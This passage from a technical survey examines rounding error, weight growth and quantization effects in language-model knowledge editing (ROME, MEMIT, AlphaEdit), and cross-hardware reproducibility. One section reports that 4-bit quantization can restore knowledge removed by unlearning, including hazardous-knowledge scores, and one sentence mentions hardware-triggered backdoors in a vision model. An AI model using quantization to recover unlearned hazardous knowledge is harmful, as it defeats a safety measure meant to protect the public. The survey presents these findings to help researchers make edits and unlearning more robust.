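An inaccurate solve should also do little harm to ROME's efficacy. Even if the solver returns an inaccurate vector for $C^{-1}k_*$, the denominator in ROME's formula cancels, so the new matrix still maps $k_*$ to $v_*$, apart from some final rounding. The error would affect the answers to other prompts, because the vector determines how the change spreads to other keys. MEMIT has no such cancellation, so an inaccurate solve can also weaken the new facts.

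Rounding errors may affect the model's output on ordinary text less than the error in the weights suggests. Inverting $C$ magnifies errors most along the directions where $C$ is smallest, which the model uses least on ordinary text. Two recomputed edits could therefore have weights that differ by more than a strict tolerance and still give nearly the same logits on most prompts.

### The cached key statistics

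The condition number depends partly on how many keys go into $C$. Gupta, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Editing via Minimal Precomputation*, put the number of keys at about 44 million per layer for MEMIT. The figure of 100,000 in the ROME paper probably counts passages of text rather than tokens. Collecting the keys for MEMIT took 36 hours for GPT-J and about 40 for Llama-2-7B on one GPU, so Gupta and colleagues looked for the smallest number of keys that would work.

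Each key $k$ adds a term $kk^T$ to the matrix, which raises its rank by at most one. For keys with $d$ entries, the matrix is therefore invertible only if the keys, counting those of the new facts, include $d$ that are linearly independent. This requires 6,400 independent keys for GPT-2 XL and 16,384 for GPT-J.

Using only the minimum number of keys, about 6,400 on GPT-2 XL, cut the efficacy of single edits from 99.9% to 50.4% with EMMET, an extension of ROME that can insert several facts at once. With the minimum on Llama-2-7B, some of MEMIT's matrices couldn't be inverted when the batch contained fewer than ten facts, probably because many of the keys were nearly identical. Gupta and colleagues fixed this by adding a small regularization term. They recommend collecting ten times the minimum, which is still under 0.4% of the original 44 million.

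They didn't measure condition numbers, but random-matrix theory gives a rough idea of the effect. If the keys were random and spread evenly in all directions, a sample $m$ times the minimum would give

$$\kappa \approx \left(\frac{\sqrt m + 1}{\sqrt m - 1}\right)^2$$

For evenly spread keys, the condition number is about 34 when the sample is twice the minimum size, 3.7 when it is ten times the minimum, and 1.1 for 44 million keys on GPT-J. It grows without limit as the sample shrinks toward the minimum ($m$ approaches 1). Real keys are far from evenly spread, so their condition numbers will be higher, but the calculation suggests that using a sample of ten times the minimum adds little to the keys' existing sensitivity to rounding.

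Recomputing an edit is risky when the sample is close to the minimum size, because rounding can determine whether the smallest eigenvalue comes out as zero or as a tiny positive number. The inversion might then stop with an error on one machine and return enormous numbers on another.

Many people never compute $C$ themselves. AlphaEdit's developers provide a precomputed matrix for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms, so teams that download it reuse the result of that stage of the edit instead of recomputing it.

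### AlphaEdit's eigenvalue cut-off

AlphaEdit's projection matrix depends on a yes-or-no decision about each direction. Fang and colleagues keep an eigenvector $u_i$ only if its eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, which measures how heavily the protected keys use that direction, is at most 0.01:

$$P = \sum_{\lambda_i \le 0.01} u_i u_i^T$$

Suppose an eigenvalue is 0.00997 on machine A, just below the cut-off, and 0.01003 on machine B, just above it. Machine A keeps the direction and machine B discards it. Their projection matrices then differ by $u_iu_i^T$, which has norm 1, although the eigenvalues differ by only 0.00006. A smaller discrepancy would have the same effect if the eigenvalue were closer to the cut-off.

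In FP32, a discrepancy of 0.00006 is plausible. The error in each computed eigenvalue is roughly the unit roundoff times the largest eigenvalue, so a largest eigenvalue of 1,000 would produce an error of that size. If the largest were above about 170,000, the error would exceed the cut-off, and much of what AlphaEdit treats as unused would depend on rounding. FP64 would avoid this if both machines start with the same matrix.

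A clear gap around the cut-off keeps the projection stable. If the two machines' matrices differ by $E$, and the gap $g$ between the largest eigenvalue kept and the smallest discarded is much wider than $E$, then

$$\lVert P_A - P_B \rVert \lesssim \frac{\lVert E \rVert}{g}$$

If the eigenvalues nearest the threshold were 0.004 and 0.03, the same error of 0.00006 would change the projection by only about 0.002. But each edited layer of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model has 14,336 eigenvalues, so a wide gap is unlikely to fall exactly at a threshold set in advance.

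Losing one direction probably does little harm. If AlphaEdit keeps 10,000 directions, losing one changes the projection by 1% in Frobenius norm. The protected keys have only small components along a direction with an eigenvalue near 0.01, so keeping it adds little risk to the old facts. Discarding it matters only if the new facts depend on it heavily. The weights could therefore fail a numerical tolerance while success rates stay the same.

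Two teams can check for this problem by comparing the number of directions they kept and the eigenvalues on either side of the cut-off. They can avoid it by sharing $P$ itself. MEMIT doesn't have the problem because it uses no cut-off. It penalises each direction in proportion to how heavily ordinary text uses it, so a small change in an eigenvalue changes the penalty only slightly.

AlphaEdit also adds a multiple of the identity matrix before inverting, which keeps the smallest eigenvalue away from zero. The published formula adds $I$, but Liu and colleagues add $10I$, which they give as AlphaEdit's default. In a symmetric version of the rule, if the keys' largest eigenvalue were 10,000 and the smallest were zero, the condition number would be 10,001 with $I$ and 1,001 with $10I$. The larger multiple makes the solve less sensitive to rounding but weakens the edit. For one new fact whose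 projected key has a squared length of 40, the update would make 98% of the intended change with $I$ and 80% with $10I$. That difference is far larger than any that rounding is likely to cause in a single solve.

### Searching for the target value

The search for $v_*$ can magnify a difference because each step starts from the result of the last. In plain gradient descent, the difference between two runs is multiplied at every step by about

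$$1 - \eta h$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $h$ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the difference. If the loss curves upwards and $\eta h$ is 0.1, 20 steps shrink a difference to 12% of its original size. If the loss curves downwards just as sharply, they enlarge it almost sevenfold. With at most 20 steps, the search therefore has much less room to magnify errors than a badly conditioned solve.

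ROME optimises its target vector with Adam, which rescales each entry's gradient by the recent size of that gradient. On the first step, nearly every entry therefore moves by the same distance, in a direction set by its gradient's sign. When a gradient is almost zero, rounding differences between machines can change its sign, and the entry then moves in opposite directions on the two machines. Such entries have little influence on the loss at that point, so the resulting target vectors could look noticeably different and still lead to almost the same prediction.

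When editing stops as soon as the loss falls below a threshold, a small difference in loss can make one machine run an extra step. Suppose the loss falls by 0.01 per step as it nears a threshold of 0.05, and the two machines' losses differ by 0.00001. About one edit in 1,000 would then stop at a different step. If the losses differed by 0.001, which is more plausible in BF16, about one in ten would. A team could prevent this by running the same number of steps for every fact.

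### Rounding error over 10,000 edits

Liu and colleagues provide the clearest measurement of accumulated rounding error in edited models. They wrote three programs that insert facts one at a time, using an objective like MEMIT's. In exact arithmetic, all three would give the same weights as inserting the facts together in a batch.

The programs use two running sums. After $j$ facts, the matrix $A_j$ equals the statistics matrix of the protected keys plus the sum of $kk^T$ over the new keys, and $B_j$ is the sum of $rk^T$ over the new facts, where $r$ is the residual. The batch solution is $\Delta_j = B_jA_j^{-1}$.

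- **The direct batch form** updates the two sums and computes $B_jA_j^{-1}$ afresh after every fact. It adds the result to the original weights.
- **The direct inverse** also computes $A_j^{-1}$ afresh, but it obtains the new weights by correcting the previous ones. Any error in the previous weights carries over.
- **The recursive inverse** corrects the previous weights and the previous inverse. It never inverts the full matrix again, but uses the Sherman–Morrison–Woodbury formula:

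$$A_j^{-1} = A_{j-1}^{-1} - \frac{A_{j-1}^{-1}k_jk_j^TA_{j-1}^{-1}}{1 + k_j^TA_{j-1}^{-1}k_j}$$

Liu and colleagues ran all three in FP32 on Qwen3-8B. The table shows the percentage of edits for which the model's top prediction was the requested answer. They used this stricter test for CounterFact as well as ZsRE, instead of the usual forced choice.

| Program | CounterFact, 2,000 edits | CounterFact, 10,000 edits | ZsRE, 2,000 edits | ZsRE, 10,000 edits |
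|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 97.6 | 91.3 | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| Direct batch form | 97.6 | 91.3 | 94.5 | 90.9 |
| Direct inverse | 96.9 | 88.2 | 94.1 | 88.1 |
| Recursive inverse | 95.3 | 81.2 | 91.5 | 83.9 |

Much of the decline comes from storing more facts in the same matrices, not from rounding. The batch editor lost 6.3 points on CounterFact between 2,000 and 10,000 edits for this reason. The effect of rounding is the gap between each program and the batch editor. On CounterFact, that gap grew from 2.3 to 10.1 points for the recursive inverse and from 0.7 to 3.1 points for the direct inverse.

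Scores on rephrased prompts followed the same order. After 10,000 edits on CounterFact, they were 49.0% for the batch, 46.7% for the direct inverse and 44.5% for the recursive inverse. On ZsRE, scores on unrelated prompts hardly changed, staying between 37.1% and 37.7% for all the programs.

The table has no error bars, so gaps of less than a point could be partly due to chance. The gaps after 10,000 edits are much larger, and the programs rank in the same order on both datasets, which makes accumulated error a convincing explanation.

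Rounding errors seem too small to cause a ten-point loss just by adding up. Ten thousand relative errors of 0.00000006 total at most 0.06%. The real total could be higher because each update involves many roundings, but the inverse probably also magnifies errors as the program passes them from one edit to the next. The paper doesn't give the condition number of $A_j$, which would help show whether this happens.

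The recursive inverse is popular because it is fast. Liu and colleagues used it to complete 10,000 edits of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model in nine hours on one GPU, compared with 15 to 18 hours for MEMIT, EMMET and AlphaEdit. A team that wants the speed could run the recursion in FP64, which would require storing about 1.6 GB instead of 0.8 GB for each layer's inverse. It could also recompute the inverse from $A_j$ every few hundred edits, which would remove the error stored in the inverse but leave the error already in the weights. Liu and colleagues tested neither option.

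The experiment didn't vary the hardware, so it can't show how much the edited weights would differ between two machines. Two machines running the recursive inverse would round differently at every edit, and the recursion could magnify those differences just as it magnified the error relative to the batch. The weights might then differ by more than any reasonable tolerance, even if both models scored about 81% on CounterFact.

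That agreement would mislead both labs into concluding that the method scores 81%, when an accurate calculation gives 91%. They would also miss the ten-point loss if their arithmetic were identical, but comparing their results with the direct batch form or an FP64 run would reveal it.

Some departures from the batch result occur because the programs are solving slightly different problems, and more precise arithmetic wouldn't remove them. In MEMIT, for example, an edit to one layer changes the keys for the next. Liu and colleagues allowed for this on Qwen3-8B, using the direct batch form to avoid accumulated error. After 10,000 edits, CounterFact success was 89.7% with targets from the original model and 93.8% with targets from the current model, compared with 92.1% for the batch.

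### Growth of the edited weights

An editor inverts one matrix and edits another, the weight matrix. Their condition numbers are easy to confuse. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the weight matrix in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*. They applied ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND to Llama-2-7B, one CounterFact fact after another. With all three methods, the condition number of the edited matrix rose rapidly as the largest singular value kept growing and the smallest barely changed.

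In the extreme case, someone inserts the same fact $N$ times and each edit adds the same matrix, so the largest singular value of the total change is $N$ times that of one edit. Real edits aren't identical, but they overlap enough to change the weights repeatedly in some of the same directions.

Ma and colleagues studied lost knowledge rather than rounding. They derived an upper bound on how far a key would have to move for the edited matrix to return the key's old value, and this bound rises with the condition number. Their remedy, PRUNE, shrinks the largest singular values of the accumulated update. It preserved more of the models' general abilities in tests of reasoning, summarisation, question answering and inference, with little loss of editing performance.

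A model multiplies by its weight matrix and never inverts it, so the estimate $\kappa u$ for a solve doesn't apply to the test run. The largest singular value can still matter. If two machines' keys differ by $\delta k$, their values differ by at most

$$\lVert W\,\delta k \rVert \le \sigma_{\max}\lVert \delta k \rVert$$

If a long series of edits raised the matrix's largest singular value, $\sigma_{\max}$, from 10 to 1,000, a difference of 0.0001 between the keys could become a difference of 0.1 between the values, instead of 0.001. This would affect even a shipped edit, because its keys still depend on the machine. The difference would grow this much only if it lay near the direction that the matrix stretches most, and later layers might reduce the effect. A tester could check whether editing amplifies the differences by measuring the logit differences between two machines before and after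 a series of edits.

Liu and colleagues objected that PRUNE's analysis treats edits individually and doesn't describe how the weights change over time. They derived limits on the total size of the weights for three ways of editing in sequence.

| Way of editing | How the limit on growth depends on the number of edits, $t$ |
|---|---|
| Ignore earlier edits, as in repeated MEMIT | Proportional to $t$ |
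| Protect earlier edits, as in AlphaEdit | Proportional to $1 + \ln t$ |
| Match the batch solution at every step | Constant |

The total of $t$ updates of similar size grows linearly with $t$. When the editor protects earlier facts, the matrix it inverts grows with every edit, so the limit on the size of update $t$ shrinks in proportion to $1/t$. These limits add up in proportion to $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which is only about 10 after 10,000 edits.

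These limits assume that the keys and residuals stay bounded, which fails when a model is close to collapse. Large weights then produce larger keys and residuals, which lead to larger updates. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a version of MEMIT that protects earlier edits remained stable until about 6,000 edits, when its weights grew sharply and its scores dropped. With this feedback, a small rounding difference could make the model collapse slightly earlier on one machine than on another. Two labs might then report matching scores after 5,000 edits but very different ones after 6,000. Nobody appears to have tested this, but the possibility is a good reason to compare machines at several points in a long series of edits instead of only at the end.

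### Methods that limit growth

One way to prevent growth is to rotate the weight matrix $W$ instead of adding to it. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) compute an orthogonal matrix $R$, which preserves lengths and angles, and replace $W$ with $RW$. This leaves every singular value unchanged, so the matrix's condition number and size stay the same no matter how many edits follow. They report that sequential editing improved by 12.08% over existing methods and that the models kept 95.73% of their general abilities.

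Rotation also preserves the distance between two machines' weights. If both apply the same $R$, then

$$\lVert RW_A - RW_B \rVert = \lVert W_A - W_B \rVert$$

so an old difference neither grows nor shrinks. But the machines have to compute $R$ separately, from a singular value decomposition of a matrix that combines the old and new facts. If some of that matrix's singular values are close to zero, a small rounding difference can noticeably change the rotation. A stable weight matrix is therefore no guarantee of a stable calculation.

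Another approach controls the size of each update with running statistics. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, found that several editors that keep working over long sequences of edits use the same kind of normalization. These editors take the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, subtract the running mean and divide by the running standard deviation. The paper's own editor, StableEdit, adds a warm-up on a few practice edits and whitening, a fuller normalization that also removes correlations between the gradient's entries.

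On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the size of StableEdit's updates stayed bounded over 20,000 ZsRE edits, while AlphaEdit's updates grew steadily. On GPT-J, successive StableEdit updates were nearly at right angles to one another, so they interfered little. Removing StableEdit's normalization made the edits ineffective. After 20,000 edits from another dataset, WikiBigEdit, efficacy on Mistral-7B was 78.90% with normalization and 39.13% without it, almost the same as the unedited model's 39.14%.

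The running mean is recursive, like Liu and colleagues' recursive inverse, but old errors affect it much less because each new batch reduces the weight of everything before it. An error in the mean after 100 edits shrinks to a hundredth of its size by edit 10,000.

Whitening could amplify rounding differences, because it scales up the directions in which the gradients vary least, along with any rounding error in them. StableEdit's efficacy on Mistral-7B was 75.12% without whitening, nearly four points lower than with it, but the experiment doesn't show whether whitening would also increase the differences between edits made on two machines.

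## Whether an edit survives a change of number format

Copies of an edited model have the same weights only if nobody converts them to another number format. Teams often compute an edit in FP32, store the edited model in BF16 and serve it in 8 or 4 bits to save memory. Each conversion rounds every weight again, and the rounding error can be larger than the change the edit made.

### Storing an edit in BF16

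Near a weight of 0.02, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. The weights of a model released in BF16 are already BF16 values, so if an edit changes one of them by less than half this spacing, or about 0.00006, rounding to the nearest BF16 value removes the change. An edit that adds 0.00005 is therefore lost. An edit that adds 0.00007 is rounded up to a full step of 0.00012, which is 74% more than intended.

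Near 0.002, the step between BF16 values is an eighth as large as near 0.02, so a change of 0.00002 still registers, though it would be lost from a weight of 0.02. As a rule of thumb, BF16 loses any change smaller than 0.2–0.4% of the weight. An edit whose overall size is 1% of the matrix's would mostly survive, and one of 0.1% would mostly be lost from all but the smallest weights. But ROME's update is the product of a column and a row, which makes some entries much larger than others. These larger entries account for most of the edit and are the most likely to survive.

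The loss is worse if a program converts the weight back to BF16 after every edit. Suppose 100 successive edits each add 0.00005 to the same weight of 0.02. A program that keeps the running total in FP32 and converts once at the end stores about 0.025. A program that converts after each edit stores 0.02, because rounding removes each addition before the next one is made.

Rounding to BF16 also removes most small differences between two recomputed edits but enlarges the rest. If the two machines' FP32 values for a weight near 0.02 differ by 0.0000002, they usually round to the same BF16 value. About one time in 600, they fall on either side of the midpoint between two BF16 values and end up a full step apart. Most stored weights would therefore match exactly, but the hashes of the two files would still differ.

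A team can measure how much rounding changed the edit by subtracting the original matrix from the stored edited one and comparing the result with the FP32 update. It can avoid this rounding by distributing a ROME edit as two FP32 vectors that the model applies at run time. The vectors would take up about 74 kilobytes for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Rounding to 8 or 4 bits

Quantization converts weights to a format with far fewer values. The simplest kind takes a group of weights $w$ and rounds each to the nearest multiple of a step $s$:

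$$Q(w) = s\,\mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

$N$ is the number of bits. If the largest weight in a group is 0.08, the step is 0.000625 in 8 bits and 0.01 in 4 bits. If an edit changes a weight by 0.0002, that is one-fiftieth of a 4-bit step.

When someone edits a model and then quantizes it, an update smaller than the quantization step can still change a weight's rounded value, because the weights start at arbitrary points between the 4-bit values. With a step of 0.01, a weight that rises from 0.0149 to 0.0151 crosses the midpoint, so its rounded value changes from 0.01 to 0.02. A weight that rises from 0.0120 to 0.0122 rounds to 0.01 both times, so the change is lost. Lakra and Feng (2026) claim in *CACHE-UK* that rounding effectively turns any update smaller than the step to zero, which is too strong for a model quantized after editing.

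If the starting points are spread evenly, a change of size $d$ crosses a midpoint with probability $d/s$ and then moves the rounded weight by $s$. The average movement is therefore

$$\frac{d}{s} \times s = d$$

which is exactly what the edit intended. Among 100 weights that should each rise by 0.0002, about two jump by 0.01 and the other 98 stay put. The total is right on average but noisy. For an output that adds up $n$ weights, all changed by $d$ in the helpful direction and multiplied by key entries of equal size, the noise as a fraction of the intended change is

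$$\sqrt{\frac{s-d}{nd}}$$

The table uses $n$ = 14,336, as in the matrix that ROME would edit in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Change per weight | Weights that move in 4 bits | Noise in 4 bits | Weights that move in 8 bits | Noise in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 2% | 6% | 32% | 1% |
| 0.00002 | 0.2% | 19% | 3% | 5% |
| 0.000002 | 0.02% | 59% | 0.3% | 15% |

Real keys are less favourable, because a few large entries usually dominate. If only 100 entries mattered, the noise in the first row would be 70% in 4 bits. The noise also affects other prompts. AlphaEdit chooses an update that has almost no effect on protected keys because many small changes cancel out. They no longer cancel once rounding sets some to zero and makes others fifty times larger.

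The claim is nearly right when the model was in 4 bits before the edit. Its weights are already on the grid, as in the BF16 example, so if the program rounds the edited weights to the same grid, every change smaller than half a step disappears.

### Edited models in 4 bits

Lakra and Feng edited OpenLLaMA-3B, which they had loaded in 4 bits and adapted to British financial text. They gathered over 700 facts, such as the names of chief executives, and compared their own editor, CACHE-UK, with adapted versions of ROME, MEMIT and two other editors. All five scored nearly 100% on the prompts used for the edits. On paraphrases, CACHE-UK scored 28% and the other four scored 12–22%.

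The first result is hard to reconcile with updates rounding to zero, because such edits would also fail on their own prompts. CACHE-UK avoids this rounding by writing its edits to a small adapter beside the frozen 4-bit weights. Quantization may have caused the low paraphrase scores, but the experiment had no full-precision control, so the cause could equally be the model, the facts or the adapted editors. All the scores come from a single run, and Lakra and Feng treat gaps of a few points as only indicative.

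A larger experiment suggests that 4-bit quantization alone does not necessarily ruin generalization. In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) edited an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with ZsRE facts, in ten batches of 50, using MEMIT, ordinary fine-tuning and LoRA (fine-tuning through small added matrices). They combined each editor with two quantization methods, AWQ and GPTQ, which both use sample text to limit the damage from rounding, and tried editing first and quantizing first. When they quantized first, they decompressed the model to edit it and then recompressed it, so the edit went through quantization in either order.

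The table gives the 4-bit scores in percent. Each range runs from the score for the worse order to the score for the better one. The ranges are calculated from the published error of the better order and the difference between the two orders.

| Editor | AWQ: edit's own prompt | AWQ: rephrased prompts | GPTQ: edit's own prompt | GPTQ: rephrased prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 92–93 | 89 | 81–84 | 69–80 |
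| Fine-tuning | 95–99 | 79–84 | 43–79 | 24–60 |
| LoRA | 92–100 | 60–74 | 21–58 | 14–41 |

MEMIT with AWQ scored 89% on rephrased prompts, against 12% for the adapted MEMIT in the CACHE-UK experiment. The two experiments used different models and facts, so the gap can't be attributed to one cause, but 4-bit precision alone is unlikely to explain the lower score. MEMIT also did about as well when its edits started from weights on the 4-bit grid. Either enough of its changes were larger than half a grid step, or recompression moved the grid.

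How well an edit survives 4-bit quantization depends on the quantization method. LoRA's best score on the edits' own prompts was 100% with AWQ but 58% with GPTQ. The corresponding scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, were 59% and 58%, so that test alone would not have revealed the difference. When Kolbeinsson and colleagues lowered the precision from 8 bits to 2, the steepest losses came between 4 bits and 2.

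### Unlearned models in 8 and 4 bits

Unlearning methods are closely related to editing because they change a model so that it no longer reproduces certain knowledge. They usually make tiny changes to many weights. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that 4-bit quantization can bring the knowledge back. Across methods designed to protect other abilities, unlearned models retained on average 21% of the targeted knowledge in full precision and 83% in 4 bits.

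The next table shows their results for a model trained to forget the Harry Potter novels. Gradient ascent (GA) raises the model's loss on the novels, and negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the novels as answers to avoid. Each method also protects other knowledge, either by training on related text or by keeping predictions on that text close to the original model's. The scores measure how closely the model's output matches the novels' text and the correct answers to questions about them, so lower scores mean more forgetting.

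| Model | Text: full | 8-bit | 4-bit | Questions: full | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 59.4 | 45.1 | 36.8 |
| GA, continued training | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 33.7 |
| GA, matched predictions | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 | 15.1 | 10.1 | 34.6 |
| NPO, continued training | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 31.9 |
| NPO, matched predictions | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 13.7 | 11.2 | 34.2 |

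The forgetting survived almost intact when the models were quantized to 8 bits. At 4 bits, they answered questions nearly as well as the quantized original model, which scored 36.8. The first GA model still reproduced far less of the text, so part of its unlearning survived.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain the failure much as Lakra and Feng do. They argue that the weight changes are too small to exceed a quantization step, so the two quantized models end up nearly the same. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which knowledge returns if most of the weights round to their old values. But the calculation above shows that this isn't sufficient, because even if 98% of weights keep their old values, the remaining 2% can carry the whole intended change on average. Two other effects may complete the explanation, though neither has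 been tested directly. First, unlearning typically uses learning rates of 0.00001 or lower, so its changes may be small enough for noise to swamp them. Second, quantization moves nearly every weight, often by much more than unlearning did, and an effect tuned to the original weights may not work on the shifted ones.

Larger changes survive quantization better. Zhang, Wang and colleagues raised the learning rate but updated only the parts of the model most involved in the unwanted knowledge. At 4 bits, this lowered the text score of NPO with continued training from 66.0 to 0.0. The side effects varied by method. For GA with continued training, the score on a truthfulness test fell from 35.1 to 0.2 even before quantization. Enlarging an edit so that it survives quantization could similarly reduce its specificity.

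Two newer methods survived conversion much better. *KUDA* (2026) describes unlearning in BF16 and then converting the model to 8 and 4 bits with the protocol of Zhang, Wang and colleagues. Some scores fluctuated in 4 bits and the model lost some general ability, but the forgotten knowledge did not consistently return.

Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report figures for a conversion from FP16 in *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning*. The hazardous-knowledge score is accuracy on multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and cyber threats, on which random guessing would score 25%.

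| Model | Hazardous knowledge | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 52.6% | 58.6% |
| Unlearned, FP16 | 24.4% | 57.7% |
| Unlearned, then 8-bit | 25.4% | 57.1% |
| Unlearned, then 4-bit | 26.8% | 56.6% |

Converting the unlearned model to 4 bits undid only about 9% of the drop in hazardous knowledge. Unlearning a model that was already in 4 bits gave 26.3%, which differs from 26.8% by no more than two random seeds might differ from each other.

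This method leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a few thousand gates, which turn down selected entries of the key vector $k$ in each layer. A gate of 0.9 removes 90% of an entry's contribution. The same change in the weight matrix would shrink a weight of 0.02 to 0.002. That change of 0.018 is nearly two 4-bit steps in the earlier example, and 90 times larger than an update of 0.0002. The gates' success is therefore poor evidence that a ROME or MEMIT edit would survive, since those edits add dense and mostly small changes to the weights. The test would be even easier to pass if the gates stayed in 16 bits while the weights were converted to 4.

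### Whether the served model is still the same edit

Under the bitwise view, an edit does not survive a change of number format. The 4-bit file has different bits from the BF16 file, so it is a new model and needs its own tests and hash. Two teams can still reproduce the conversion exactly if they round to the nearest value with the same steps. This is harder with GPTQ, which adjusts weights using an inverse matrix computed from sample text. The result of that computation depends on the machine, as it does for the solve in the editing procedure.

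A tolerance tight enough to compare two machines would probably reject any 4-bit model, edited or not. A more useful comparison isolates the edit's effect. Let $m$ be the new answer's lead over the old one in logits. The share of the edit that survives is

$$\frac{m^{\text{edited}}_{4} - m^{\text{original}}_{4}}{m^{\text{edited}}_{16} - m^{\text{original}}_{16}}$$

where the subscripts give the number of bits. Suppose Rome trails Paris by 6 in the original BF16 model and leads by 4 after the edit, a shift of 10. If Rome trails by 5 in the quantized original and leads by 3 in the quantized edited model, the shift is 8 and 80% of the edit has survived. Quantizing the unedited model as well is essential. Without that control, the Harry Potter question scores of 32–35 in 4 bits would look like partial forgetting compared with the original's 59.4.

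Under the statistical view, the served model can count as having the same edit if its scores stay within bounds set in advance. Each score needs its own bound because quantization can lower the score on rephrased prompts much more than the score on the edit's own prompt. For a safety edit, the model must still pass every critical prompt in the number format used for serving.

Those tests should also run on the serving hardware, because a model that passes on one machine may fail on another. Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* that an untrusted supplier can make a vision model's weights behave differently on different hardware.

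## How the machine compares with the seed, the code and the test protocol

Two laboratories that edit the same model rarely differ only in their hardware. They may also use different random seeds, versions of the editing code and rules for marking an answer correct, and any of these can change the scores. None of the editing experiments discussed so far changed only the machine, so the evidence on how much it matters compared with these other factors is indirect. That evidence comes from a protein model, a rerun of AlphaEdit by a second team, and experiments that changed the editing code or the scoring rules.

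### Platform, recompilation and seed in AlphaFold 3

The AlphaFold 3 experiments by Pazienza separate the causes most clearly. For each of 60 proteins, the model predicted how a small molecule (the ligand) binds to it. For each random seed, AlphaFold 3 generates five candidate structures and returns the one it scores highest. Pazienza used five seeds per protein, making 300 predictions on each machine, and kept the inputs, weights and settings the same. On the chips in the main comparison, Pazienza ran each prediction twice, in separate processes that each recompiled the program. The repeat runs show how much recompilation changes the results on the same machine.

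A prediction counts as correct if the ligand lies within 0.2 nanometres of its measured position and passes physical plausibility checks. The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

| What changed | Top candidate changed | Correctness changed |
|---|---|---|
| Recompilation on either of two TPUs | 0% | 0% |
| Recompilation on an NVIDIA L4 GPU | 7.3% | 1.7% (0.3–3.3) |
| TPU v5e to TPU v6e | 18.0% | 3.7% (1.7–5.7) |
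| TPU v6e to L4 GPU | 20.7% | 3.3% (1.0–6.0) |
| New seed on the TPU v6e | Not comparable | 9.7% (5.0–15.0) |

A new seed changed correctness almost three times as often as a new platform did. This ratio is rough because the new platform changed correctness in only 11 of 300 predictions (3.7%). On the GPU, recompilation also accounts for part of the platform's effect. Subtracting it leaves 1.7 percentage points for correctness, which could be due to chance. There is no seed figure for the top candidate because each seed draws its own five structures, which can't be matched one to one with those from another seed.

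"Platform" covers more than the chip. The two TPUs used the same compiler version, but moving to the GPU also changed the default precision and the software that generates code for the chip.

Near-ties explain many of the changes. Between the TPUs, the top candidate changed in 38.3% of predictions in the fifth with the narrowest scoring margins, and in 6.7% of those in the fifth with the widest. Across nine comparisons, a change of candidate also altered correctness 39 times, usually with little movement of the ligand. In 33 of those cases, both predicted positions were close enough to the measured one, but only one passed the check on the ligand's distance from the protein.

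AlphaFold 3 normally runs its trunk, the large first part of the network, in BF16. Pazienza changed the trunk's number format and the precision of matrix multiplication separately, and counted how often the TPU v6e and the L4 chose different candidates. Higher precision removed nearly all the disagreement, but only in one combination of the two settings.

| | Default multiplication | Highest-precision multiplication |
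|---|---|---|
| BF16 trunk | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| FP32 trunk | 20.0% | 0.3% |

With both changes, any two of the five accelerators tested agreed on 98.0–99.7% of predictions, and the program took about 1.5 times as long. The predictions became no more accurate, with a success rate of 70.7% on all five accelerators, compared with 70.0–71.0% at the default settings.

### What carries over to language models

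Near-ties matter here too, because a language model also turns small differences in score into a choice. The lesson about precision also applies. Loading a model in FP32 for editing changes the format of the numbers but may not change the precision of the multiplications, which some software runs in TF32 by default. In AlphaFold 3, making only one of these two changes had almost no effect.

One determinism setting made the L4 return identical results after every recompilation, but the L4 still disagreed with the TPU v6e on 21.0% of predictions. Turning the setting on also changed the L4's top candidate in 11.3% of cases, so any description of the environment should include such settings.

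AlphaFold 3 selected different best candidates on the TPU v5e and the L4 in 26.4% of cases when it chose among candidates from one seed, and in 48.3% when it chose among those from 20 seeds. This is probably because the top two scores tend to be closer when there are more candidates. Similarly, if a team runs an edit 20 times and keeps the highest-scoring version, its choice might depend on the machine, even if all 20 edits are good.

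The three-to-one ratio between seed and platform doesn't carry over to model edits. A new seed gives AlphaFold 3 five new candidates, which is more like sampling a new answer from a language model than recomputing an edit. The seed has no effect when a shipped edit is scored by forced choice, and its effect on a recomputed edit depends on the method.

### A second laboratory reruns AlphaEdit

Suresh and Hariharan reran AlphaEdit with its official code, which they changed only to fix software dependency problems. Like Fang and colleagues, they inserted 2,000 facts in batches of 100. They also tested each model before editing it, which is a useful control because the unedited model's weights should be the same in both laboratories.

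The table gives the results for Llama3-8B. All the scores are percentages except fluency.

| Score | Unedited: original | Unedited: rerun | Edited: original | Edited: rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact efficacy | 7.85 | 7.80 | 98.90 | 99.25 |
| CounterFact generalization | 10.58 | 10.58 | 94.22 | 93.40 |
| CounterFact specificity | 89.48 | 89.48 | 67.88 | 68.96 |
| CounterFact fluency | 635.23 | 568.69 | 622.49 | 569.48 |
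| CounterFact consistency | 24.14 | 3.55 | 32.40 | 3.44 |
| ZsRE efficacy | 36.99 | 37.02 | 94.47 | 94.45 |
| ZsRE generalization | 36.34 | 36.33 | 91.13 | 90.68 |
| ZsRE specificity | 31.89 | 31.89 | 32.55 | 32.93 |

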